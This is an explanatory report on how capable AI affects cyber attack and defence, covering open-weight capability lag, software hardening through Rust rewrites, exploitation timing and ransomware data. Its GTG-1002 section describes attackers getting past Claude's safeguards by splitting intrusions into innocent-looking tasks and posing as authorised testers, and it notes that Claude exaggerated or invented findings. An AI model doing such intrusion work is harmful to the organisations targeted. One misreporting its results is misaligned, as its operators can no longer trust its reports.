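Publishing a flaw that has no patch would be worse for both of them. Anthropic's policy aims to release details after 90 days, with exceptions, but in June Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the deadline and were still secret. He treated this as a failure of transparency. Secrecy may also have been the safer choice if the maintainers were still working on a fix, since most users could have done nothing with the information. But a company that knew about a flaw could have turned off the affected feature or disconnected the machine until the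 patch arrived.

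## Can critical software be hardened before highly capable AI is widely available?

Defenders can probably harden some critical software in time, but not most of it. In 2026, selected companies had access to the strongest hacking models about nine weeks before a similar model was generally released, and perhaps half a year before anyone could download a comparable one. Owners who install patches quickly can fix many individual flaws in that time. AI has also made it much cheaper to rewrite software so that whole kinds of flaws can't occur, but doing this for the software that infrastructure depends on would still take years.

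### How long is the head start?

Under staged access, a developer gives a powerful model to selected defenders before releasing it to everyone else. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners on 7 April 2026 and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use nine weeks later, on 9 June. Attackers who can't get past Fable 5's safeguards have to wait for an open-weight model with similar capabilities.

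*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that leading open-weight models trail frontier models in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI calls this lag preparation time for defenders, but warns that it doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview made.

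The lag also depends on the task. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) scored models on how far they got towards a working exploit when given known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, averaged 32.2%. The US models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

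The evaluation company Vals later found a much smaller gap when it had models break into simulated company networks. According to the Romanian news report *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, from Mediafax, a downloadable DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met about 81%. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. Open-weight models therefore seem closer to the best models at ordinary break-ins than at writing advanced exploits, which puts organisations with weak passwords and unpatched servers at risk.

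People disagree about whether an open-weight model has already caught up with Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026) says in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 had caught up by early autumn, about five months after Glasswing began. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index that combines several tests and places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, which would probably put it slightly behind Mythos Preview.

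There is some evidence that defenders used the head start. Mediafax summarises a study of 13 large US companies in Glasswing. After receiving Mythos Preview, they disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from the trend at 267 Chinese technology firms, which couldn't join. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was about 40%. The smaller figure is probably the better guide because those firms are more like the 13. However, Anthropic chose the participants, and the study counted disclosed flaws rather than installed patches.

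### When will more capable models arrive?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra during 2027. Its deputy technology chief, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), bases this forecast on a lag of four to six months. He advises organisations to assume any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is out of date.

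Forecasts of when AI will do programming and research without people differ far more. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, depicts AI overtaking the best human programmers in early 2027, though they have since changed their dates. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Part of the gap arises because doing every task is much harder than programming. The survey also predates today's agents.

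Defenders are short of time whether or not AI models can run a research laboratory, because models can already attack networks on their own. Defenders' head start also restarts with each stronger model and lasts only until open-weight models match it. If that takes five months, software owners who need three months to fix the flaws a new model finds will finish two months early, while those who need eight months will finish three months late with every new model.

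| What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|
| A Mythos-class model goes from restricted to general release | 9 weeks |
| Open-weight models catch up on hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| A privately reported flaw is fixed in a typical company's systems | 3–5 months |
| A water company that updates once a year installs a fix | About 8 months |

The last two rows use the rough estimates from the discussion of patching delays. A typical company could only just keep up by repairing one flaw at a time, but a water company that waits for its yearly shutdown to make repairs could not keep up.

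### Will defenders run out of flaws to fix?

The case for hardening software by repairing it depends on each version of a program having a finite number of flaws. Lambert expects the current surge in published vulnerabilities to level off, though only after a long time.

Programs keep gaining new flaws as they change. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws. Each month its maintainers remove a fifth of those that remain, and its programmers add 10 more. After a year about 115 are left, and the number eventually settles at about 50. If the programmers use AI to write more code and add 20 flaws a month, the number settles at about 100. The flaws never run out, but the program becomes much safer as long as the maintainers keep searching.

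Stronger models make the problem harder because they can find flaws that earlier models missed. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox after an older model had found 22, although Mozilla had also improved its search system in between. AISI saw a similar pattern with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built with security specialists, deliberately without planting a route in. GPT-5.6 Sol never took control of the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run. The newer model typically took about 15 hours and cost about $168.

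Help Net Security lists several reasons for caution about that result. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections, and a badly configured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The models also attacked the whole network, including its settings, so we can't infer from their success how many software flaws remained. The result does show that surviving attacks by one model is weak evidence of safety against the next model.

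Researchers could estimate how many flaws remain by searching the same code twice and counting the flaws found both times. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws, an independent one finds 80, and 40 appear in both. The second search found 40% of the first search's flaws, so it probably found about 40% of all the flaws. That suggests a total of 200, of which about 60 remain unfound. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. If some flaws are hard for both searches to find, the true total is higher.

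Nobody seems to have published counts of the flaws that successive models find in one unchanged program. Each model probably runs out of flaws it can find eventually, and a stronger model then finds more. If so, defenders getting each stronger model first matters a great deal. Getting them first would matter less if programmers could stop making some kinds of mistake altogether.

### Removing a whole class of flaws

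Memory safety removes one of the largest classes of software vulnerability. In C and C++, programmers decide how much memory each piece of data gets and when to release it, and the language does little to stop mistakes. A program that copies 100 characters into a space for 64 overwrites whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses those characters can sometimes make the computer run their own instructions. Another common mistake is using memory after the program has released it, when it may already hold something else.

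Rust prevents both mistakes. Its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, tracks which part of the code owns each piece of data. It adds code to free the data's memory when the owner has finished with it, and rejects any program that might use that memory afterwards. It also adds checks that stop the program if it tries to read or write past the end of a list. A mistake that might have let an attacker in then causes a crash at worst, though a pump controller that keeps crashing is still out of service.

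Programmers can switch off some of these guarantees in code they mark as "unsafe". They need to do this when a program deals directly with hardware or older C code, and a mistake in unsafe code can still corrupt memory.

Microsoft reported in 2019 that memory errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year, and Google found a similar share among serious bugs in Chrome in 2020. These reports seem to be the source of the claim, often made by advocates of Rust, that about 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors. Both companies were counting flaws in very large programs written mostly in C and C++, so the figure is reasonable for similar software but isn't the share for all software. It also doesn't measure the share of break-ins that memory errors cause.

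### The Great Refactor

AI could make it affordable to move old code to Rust. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, sets a target of translating 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030. A new non-profit would spend about $100 million over five years. Its engineers would pick widely used packages with few maintainers, translate them with AI, check that each new version behaves like the old one, and help users switch.

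Bradley and Sastry estimate that this would save about $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million, and that every vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, so the average vulnerability costs $27,000. To save $2 billion, the project would have to remove about 74,000 memory errors. If memory errors are 70% of all vulnerabilities, the code must contain roughly one vulnerability in every 1,000 lines. That seems high for mature software, where attackers can't use most bugs. But even if the true rate were a tenth of that, the project would save about $200 million, twice its cost.

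IFP also points to Android, where the share of vulnerabilities caused by memory errors fell from 76% to 24% in six years. This is good evidence that safer languages work on a large scale, but weaker evidence for rewriting old code, because Google achieved the drop mainly by writing new code in safer languages and leaving most old code alone. Its engineers argued in 2024 that old code has fewer flaws per line because people have already found and fixed many of them, which is a reason to start with new code. The case for translating old code is stronger now that AI is good at finding the flaws that remain in it.

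### What automatic translation can do so far

Intel contributed a tool called IDEAS to TRACTOR, DARPA's programme for translating C into Rust. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes the tool in detail.

IDEAS uses ordinary software, not the language model, to plan the translation from C to Rust. The software works out which parts of a program depend on which others, then gives the model one function or data structure at a time, along with the Rust code already written and examples of how the rest of the program uses that part. The compiler rejects any translation that contains unsafe code, and the model tries again. The model also writes a small adapter so that the remaining C code can use the new Rust part. When tests are available, IDEAS runs the partly translated program against them before moving on.

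The programme's evaluators supplied 80 small C projects, each 150 to 3,000 lines long. IDEAS translated them with feedback from tests. Its translations passed every test for 75 projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and for 70 with GPT-5.4.

Arvinte and Cornelius then used IDEAS without tests on a much larger task, translating about 112,000 lines of code for the version-control system git into Rust with no unsafe sections. This cost around $2,500, or about 55 cents for each of roughly 4,600 parts. The result compiled but didn't work properly. One command crashed immediately because the translation compared the locations of two pieces of data instead of their contents. The model had also left several file operations as empty placeholders, which the compiler accepted.

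Repairing the program took eight hours of human work and about $6.50 in model fees. A standard set of benchmark commands then ran without crashing, and one command gave exactly the right output on a real project. This is very cheap, but those checks cover only part of what the program can do. Although a compiler can guarantee that a program doesn't corrupt memory, it can't guarantee that the program behaves correctly.

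Many of the packages that most need rewriting lack good tests. Arvinte and Cornelius had Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries. On average, the tests exercised 88% of the possible paths at decision points in the code and cost $13 per library. These tests guided translation about as well as tests written by experts. But none of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines, and nobody yet knows how well the method works on a program with a million lines.

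Software for industrial devices is even harder to rewrite in Rust. It often controls hardware directly, which requires unsafe code, and some devices use chips that Rust doesn't fully support.

### The port of Bun

The largest well-documented translation so far is that of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it to Rust from Zig, a language newer than C that also leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that AI agents translated 535,496 lines and got the new code to pass all of Bun's tests in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

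Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an early version of Claude Fable 5. He first spent about three hours working out rules for the translation with the model, and tried them on three files. Up to 64 agents then worked at once. One agent wrote each piece, two others checked it for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents fixed in the same way before turning to the failing tests. At public prices, the model use would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents a line.

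The new version fixed 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the last Zig release, including many memory leaks. After repeating one task 2,000 times, the old version was using 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the new one 0.6.

By July the team had also found and fixed 19 defects that the port had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but works differently. In one case, a necessary step was written inside a check. Zig runs the step in every version of the program, but Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so the step was silently skipped. Another defect cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. That defect also exposed an old mistake that made the program go past the end of a list, but Rust's check stopped the program before it could corrupt memory.

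The port is also only partly memory-safe. In July about 4% of its Rust code was in unsafe sections. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI agents produced in May, counted 13,365 of these sections and estimated that about 4,000 would have to stay, mostly because Bun relies on large C and C++ components. The audit also found functions that were declared safe but weren't.

The programming tool Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, which Willison confirmed by inspecting his copy. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. The software company Prisma found that in its service the Rust version behaved better than the previous stable release, but warned that the unsafe code still needed auditing. The stable release, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 August, so the job took three and a half months.

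The Great Refactor would need the equivalent of about 187 Bun ports. If each took three and a half months, 20 teams could finish in a little under three years. The target seems technically possible by 2030, if someone pays for it soon and the other projects go as smoothly as the Bun port did.

AI-assisted rewrites like Bun's may be hard to repeat across critical software. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the software newsletter writer Gergely says such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily. The Great Refactor targets packages with good tests but few maintainers, and there are probably far fewer of these than packages that lack both good tests and maintainers.

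### Does a rewrite throw away tested code?

Programmers have long warned against rewriting working software. In a 2000 essay, Joel Spolsky argued that old code looks messy partly because it contains years of bug fixes. A strange line may be there because one model of printer needs it, and nobody wrote that down. A rewrite can lose what programmers learned from users and bring back failures that were fixed years ago.

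Sumner replies that he didn't redesign anything. The agents translated each file almost line by line, so a strange line in the old code should have a counterpart in the new code. The same tests, which make over a million checks, ran on both versions. AI has also removed much of the usual disruption of a rewrite, because the team didn't have to stop other work for a year.

This answers the objection for behaviour that the tests cover. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why anyone should trust those tests to catch mistakes in a million lines of new code when they had missed so many bugs in the old code. He thinks programmers remove bugs mainly through effort, whatever language they use.

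Kelley is right that passing the tests doesn't prove the two versions behave alike, as the 19 defects show. But the tests didn't have to catch every memory error in the new code, because the compiler rules them out in the safe parts. Bun replaced a steady stream of memory errors with a batch of translation mistakes, most of which probably appeared within months. That is a good trade for a programming tool that people can restart. In a program that controls a dam, even one new defect could be serious, so the owner would need to run both versions side by side for a long time before switching.

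### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification could show that two versions of a program behave alike, or rule out many other kinds of flaw. Engineers first write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do. For a program that sorts a list, the specification might say that the output contains the same items as the input and that no item is larger than the one after it. Engineers then prove that the code meets the specification for every possible input, whereas testing checks only the inputs that someone tried.

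People have rarely formally verified software because it takes so much work. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers finished verifying in 2009. It had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. At that rate, verifying the 100 million lines in the Great Refactor would take about 230,000 person-years.

AI suits this work because a small, trusted program can check every step of a proof. If a model writes a wrong proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again, so nobody has to review the proof by hand. Models have become much better at writing such proofs, which has probably reduced the cost a lot. It is unclear how far the cost has fallen for large, ordinary programs. IFP expects translation into Rust to help too, because the Rust compiler already establishes some of the facts a proof needs.

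If proofs became easier to produce, people would still have to decide what to prove. A hospital's record system could meet its specification and still show records to the wrong staff if whoever wrote it forgot a rule. Proofs also depend on assumptions, such as that the processor works as its maker describes, and engineers have to update the proofs whenever the code changes. For the next few years, verification makes the most sense for small programs that many others rely on, such as encryption software and the core of an operating system.

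### What no rewrite reaches

Removing 70% of a system's flaws reduces break-ins by less than 70%, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a system has ten flaws that would each let an attacker in, and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is about 89%. If a rewrite removes seven of the ten, that chance falls only to about 49%.

Some of the worst software flaws are not memory errors. In 2021, attackers around the world exploited a flaw in Log4j, a small package that programs use to record what they do. Log4j was written in Java, a memory-safe language, but it followed instructions hidden in the text it recorded, much as an AI agent can follow instructions in an email.

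Many attackers don't need a software flaw. The thieves who used tokens stolen from Drift would have got into the same Salesforce accounts even if every program involved had been written in Rust. Anthropic's agents broke into real companies through weak passwords and services that required no login, which are mistakes in how people set up software. Bradley and Sastry expect attackers to rely more on other methods, especially deceiving people, as memory errors become rarer. A caller who pretends to be from the IT department can get a clerk's password even if the system has no flaws.

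Rewriting software also can't protect old devices whose makers no longer update them, so the National Cyber Security Centre recommends more than fixing code. It tells organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and to replace any internet-facing system that they can't scan, patch or monitor. It also recommends using passkeys, which work only on the real website and so can't be stolen by a fake login page, keeping tested backups, and rehearsing how to isolate and restore systems after an attack. Most organisations could start on this now, without waiting for AI to rewrite their software.

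## Is more damage being done, and to whom?

Attackers are probably doing more damage than they were in 2022, though not on every measure. AI seems to explain only a small part of the change so far. Organisations are falling behind on patches, and recovering from ransomware costs more, but typical ransom payments have fallen. Small organisations are worse than large ones at stopping attacks. The most detailed figures end in October 2025, months before the strongest hacking models appeared, so they are little use for judging those models' effect.

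### Which flaws do attackers use?

Attackers are known to have used only about 1.5% of published vulnerabilities, according to the *Independent Reproducibility Guide* from Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how soon attackers exploit new flaws. Many of the other flaws are in software that few people run, or give an attacker nothing worth having. Attackers also have limited time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites 2017 research that put the average time to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit at about three weeks. A criminal whose existing exploit still works on thousands of machines has little reason to spend three weeks on another.

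The number of flaws known to be exploited depends on who counts them, and no count can include attacks that nobody noticed. *Zero Day Clock* (2026), by the security blogger Jericho, gives totals for March 2026 of 1,536 at the US agency CISA, 4,621 at VulnCheck and 6,810 at VulnDB, a commercial database that Jericho works on. CISA relies on a restricted set of trusted reports. WithSecure's *Time to next exploit* (2025) notes that this makes its entries dependable, though critics complain that it leaves out flaws that attackers have reportedly used.

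Most of the security flaws that attackers use constantly are old. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), found signs of recent exploitation for 991 of the 1,526 flaws then in CISA's catalogue. Attackers used nearly half of these almost every day, and 80% of that group had entered the CVE list before 2024, which gave organisations about two years to patch them.

Organisations got worse at patching the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025.

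| Flaws in CISA's catalogue | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number a typical organisation had to patch | 11 | 16 |
| Share fully patched | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to patch fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share still open four weeks after detection | 27% | 35% |

The last row comes from a separate set of more than a billion scan records, which goes back further. In 2022 about 45% of the vulnerable copies of software that scanners found were still unpatched after four weeks, so organisations were patching faster in 2025. But scanners also found almost eight times as many vulnerable copies in 2025, and the number still unpatched after four weeks rose from 31 million to 184 million. Part of that rise came from the growth of CISA's catalogue, which was only a few months old at the start of 2022.

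### Does exploitation now follow disclosure within a day?

OODA Loop's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* reports that the mean time from discovering a vulnerability to exploiting it fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. This widely repeated claim comes from the Zero Day Clock.

The Clock calculates the mean from flaws that attackers are known to have used. For each flaw, it counts the days between publication in the US vulnerability database and the earliest record of exploitation. It then groups the flaws by the year in their CVE number, drops the highest and lowest 5%, and averages the rest. The figures as of May 2026 were as follows.

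| Year of flaw | Exploited flaws | Median gap | Mean gap | Exploited by the day of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 450 | 68 days | 263 days | 34% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 days | 127 days | 42% |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 days | 53 days | 48% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 days | 21 days | 54% |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 days | 2.4 days | 68% |

The mean for 2026 is based on 44 flaws, none of which could have had a gap of much more than four months, because the year was only four months old. If attackers exploited 100 of each year's new flaws, 50 on the day of publication and 50 exactly a year later, the true mean gap would always be six months. But anyone who calculated the mean for a year's flaws four months into that year would count only those exploited on the day of publication, and would get zero. The figures for 2025, and to a lesser extent 2024, will also rise as attackers start exploiting more of those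 years' flaws.

The figures for 2018 to 2021 are probably too high, which makes the long-term fall look steeper than it was. CISA opened its catalogue in November 2021, so if attackers used a flaw in early 2018 but the earliest record of this is CISA's, the Clock counts a gap of more than three years.

Jericho adds that a flaw's publication date in the CVE system can be much later than the day it became public, so a flaw that attackers first used after disclosure can look as if they used it before. For 2024, the Zero Day Clock counted 320 flaws that attackers used before or on the day of disclosure, while VulnDB counted 89. Jericho has an interest in VulnDB's reputation and had not seen the Clock's raw data, but a gap that large means at least one of the counts is badly wrong. The Clock's website also describes its measure inconsistently, on one page as the time until a working exploit exists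 and on another as the time until attackers use one.

Still, separate data from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, show the same trend. Mandiant measures the average time from a patch to the first observed exploitation. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) reports that this average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 in 2021–22, 5 in 2023, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, attackers were using these flaws before a patch came out. Exploitation has almost certainly become faster, though probably by less than the Clock's mean suggests.

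The claim is also easy to misread, because it leaves out the flaws that nobody exploits. At the Clock's rate, attackers would exploit about 15 of every 1,000 new flaws, about eight of them by the day of publication. An owner can't patch those eight in time. Patching quickly still helps with the other seven, but the owner usually doesn't know in advance which seven they are.

### How do attackers get in?

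In Verizon's breach data for November 2024 to October 2025, attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities 31% of the time, up from 20% a year earlier. The share of breaches that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%. Exploitation was the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years.

Changes in Verizon's method account for some of that. Verizon began counting "pretexting", in which a caller invents a story to get information or access, as a separate way in. Without that change, the share for stolen credentials would have been 16%. Verizon also collected far more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. A single campaign can use one flaw against hundreds of organisations, so adding such campaigns could raise the share for exploitation even if nothing else had changed. Attackers still used stolen credentials at some point in 39% of breaches,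 more than any other method Verizon compared.

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found the opposite trend among ransomware victims. It surveyed 2,158 IT and security managers whose organisations had been attacked in the past year, and 18% blamed an exploited vulnerability, down from 32% a year earlier. Half blamed malicious email or phishing. Sophos sells security products, and the managers may not always know how the attackers got in. But Verizon's sample also changed a lot in one year, so its result doesn't show that exploitation has become the main danger for every kind of organisation.

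The share of breaches in Verizon's data that involved another company also rose, from 30% to 48%. This may mean that breaches are spreading further, since a break-in at one supplier, such as Salesloft, can expose hundreds of customers. However, Verizon also counts a breach as third-party when attackers exploit a flaw in a product the victim bought, so the rise in third-party breaches and the rise in exploitation are partly the same change counted twice.

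### Ransoms, losses and long outages

Ransomware attackers encrypt or steal an organisation's files, then demand money to restore them or keep them secret. Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, up from 44%. The median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875, and 69% of victims didn't pay.

Sophos also found that the median payment had fallen, from $1 million to $769,000. Its figures are probably higher than Verizon's because its victims all have at least 100 employees, while many of Verizon's are smaller. The survey also found that attackers encrypted data in 56% of cases, up from 50%, and that the average cost of recovery rose 11% to $1.7 million. But 66% of the victims with encrypted data restored it from backups, up 12 percentage points, so more organisations can now recover without the attackers' help.

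Total payments are harder to measure. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. Those totals leave out payments to addresses that nobody has linked to criminals, as well as the cost of lost business. Insurance figures cover only organisations that bought a policy. The Association of British Insurers reported that its members paid £197 million in cyber claims to UK businesses in 2024, more than three times the 2023 total, but one or two very large claims can make up most of a year's total.

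Nobody seems to publish a regular count of long interruptions to essential services, which would be the most useful series for judging brittleness, so there are only individual cases. In February 2024 a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, left American pharmacies and hospitals unable to submit many claims for weeks. The attackers had used a stolen password on a system that didn't require a second proof of identity. In June 2024 an attack on Synnovis, a laboratory company, led London hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. In 2025 another attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks, at an estimated cost to the UK economy of £1.9 billion.

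Nobody seems to have shown that AI mattered in any of these three attacks. Each one stopped a company that many others depended on, and recovery took weeks or months, so civilisation was already brittle in this way before attackers had capable AI agents.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected spies using Claude Code to do most of the work of breaking into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

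A person chose each target. The attackers' software then divided the attack into small technical tasks, so that each looked legitimate by itself, and gave them to copies of Claude. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were running authorised tests. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People approved the main steps, such as exploiting a flaw, using stolen credentials and the choice of what data to take.

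Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At that ratio, one person could supervise more than 20 such attacks at once. The real number would be lower, because the attackers had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made it up. For example, it claimed to have credentials that didn't work.

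Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, quoted by CyberScoop, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other defenders could look for) and said the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some critics accused Anthropic of overstating the incident or called the report "made up".

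Beaumont's complaint about evidence is fair, since outsiders can't check the number of intrusions, the link to China or the share of the work that Claude did. His point about techniques doesn't contradict Anthropic, which also says the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. The novelty, according to Anthropic, is how little human time the attacks needed. If that is right, AI's main effect would be to let the same number of spies attack more organisations.

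### Other attacks that people carried out with AI

A criminal used Claude Code for extortion in an operation that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes as large-scale. Particle News' *Anthropic details AI-driven extortion spree as it tightens safeguards on Claude* reports that it hit at least 17 organisations, including some in health care and the emergency services. The attacker used Claude to steal credentials and data, study the victims' finances and decide how much to demand. Demands ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000.

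In September 2026 Anthropic published another report titled *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), on operations it had disrupted since December 2025. CyberScoop highlights a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, and breaches by people affiliated with the criminal group ShinyHunters. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic found that people often oversaw the attacks while AI did the hands-on work.

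These cases don't show what is typical. Anthropic warned that it chose the most notable and novel activity, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. The espionage campaigns and the extortion operation together targeted roughly 70 organisations over more than a year, and some attacks failed. By comparison, Verizon counted over 22,000 breaches in one year. But Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and nobody can monitor criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers.

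AI seems to help attackers mostly with existing methods. Verizon found that fewer than 2.5% of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved uncommon techniques, and 55 known pieces of malware already used the typical technique. Existing defences against those techniques should therefore still work, but organisations without them face more people who can attack.

### What happens when attacks become cheap?

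Murphy and Stone argue that many organisations have been safe only because nobody bothered to attack them. These "trailing-edge organisations", as they call them, run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. Skilled attackers are scarce, so they choose the victims likely to earn them the most money for their time. A poorly protected firm can go years without an attack and reasonably conclude that it doesn't need to spend more on security.

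Suppose an attack on a small clinic takes $5,000 of a skilled criminal's time and has a 10% chance of earning a $20,000 ransom. The expected income is only $2,000, so the criminal leaves the clinic alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack makes an average profit of $1,500, and the clinic becomes a worthwhile target even though its security hasn't changed.

Large technology companies, by contrast, already expect determined attackers and have the staff to use AI in their own defence. Murphy and Stone therefore think that asking whether AI favours attack or defence in general misses most of the danger. A new defensive tool doesn't help a company that won't install it. They expect weak organisations to invest more in security eventually, but only after attackers have done substantial damage. They also expect AI to produce exploits sooner, so a weak company that caught up with the best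 patching practice of 2025 would still be too slow.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on labour being the main cost of an attack. A ransomware gang also has to negotiate, launder the money and avoid the police. Murphy and Stone count the risk of arrest among the things that limit attacks today, and cheaper hacking doesn't remove it. Falling ransoms also reduce a gang's income, but the attack in the example would still be profitable if the typical ransom fell from $20,000 to $6,000, a far larger drop than the 7% that Verizon found.

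### Are small firms, hospitals and utilities falling behind?

Small organisations are less likely than large ones to stop a ransomware attack. Sophos found that those with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34% of attacks before the attackers could encrypt data or extort money, compared with 46% for those with 3,001 to 5,000. Sophos says the small ones are falling further behind. The survey includes only organisations that suffered an attack, so it can't show whether attackers are choosing small ones more often.

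Verizon found that about 96% of ransomware victims of known size had fewer than 1,000 employees. But well over 99% of all firms are that small, so a given large firm is still more likely to be a victim than a given small one. This fits Murphy and Stone's account of why small firms have been fairly safe. If they are right about AI, attacks per small firm should rise faster than attacks per large firm. Nobody seems to have published the yearly figures that would test this.

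Many small firms would be easy targets. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% required a second proof of identity at login. Even the organisations that patch early are under strain. Verizon found that owners fixed 12% of vulnerable copies before the flaw entered CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 17% in 2024. They fixed 30% more copies than the year before, but the number of vulnerable copies grew faster. The evidence that the patching workload is outgrowing everyone's capacity is stronger than the evidence that small organisations are losing ground to large ones.

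*Hospitals.* A summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) lists 1,438 breaches in health care. Attackers got in through vulnerabilities in 20% of them, compared with 31% across all sectors. Staff mistakes, such as sending records to the wrong person, are a common cause of health care breaches, so the lower share doesn't mean hospitals patch well. The study counts stolen or exposed data but doesn't measure how long treatment stopped.

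*Public bodies and utilities.* Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 40% of breaches in public administration, although Verizon warns that few contributors supply this data and that governments have to report more than companies do. In Sophos' survey, 72% of local and state government bodies paid the ransom, the highest share of any sector. A town that can't restore its own systems may feel it has no choice. Water and electricity companies are the hardest to judge, because neither study reports separate results for local utilities. Their slow maintenance schedules make them likely to fall behind, but no good figures show whether they have.

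### How much of the change is due to AI?

Most of the measured changes began before AI could have caused them. In Mandiant's series, the average time to exploitation fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025. It had already fallen by 58 days by 2023, when language models were still poor at writing exploits. Better-organised criminals and more spying with flaws that nobody else knew about are more likely causes of that earlier fall.

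Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI for the rise in exploitation. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data predates the surge in AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities. The study is a better guide than Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which focuses on AI while acknowledging that the data predates the latest models.

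AI may still have contributed indirectly. Researchers have used it to find flaws since at least 2024, and every new flaw adds to the patching workload. Attackers also use it widely. Verizon found that the typical attacker in its AI data had sought AI help with 15 different techniques. This shows that attackers find AI useful, but not how many of their attacks would have failed without it. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar attackers with and without AI, which is difficult because they can't recruit criminals for a controlled trial.

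### What would a quiet period show?

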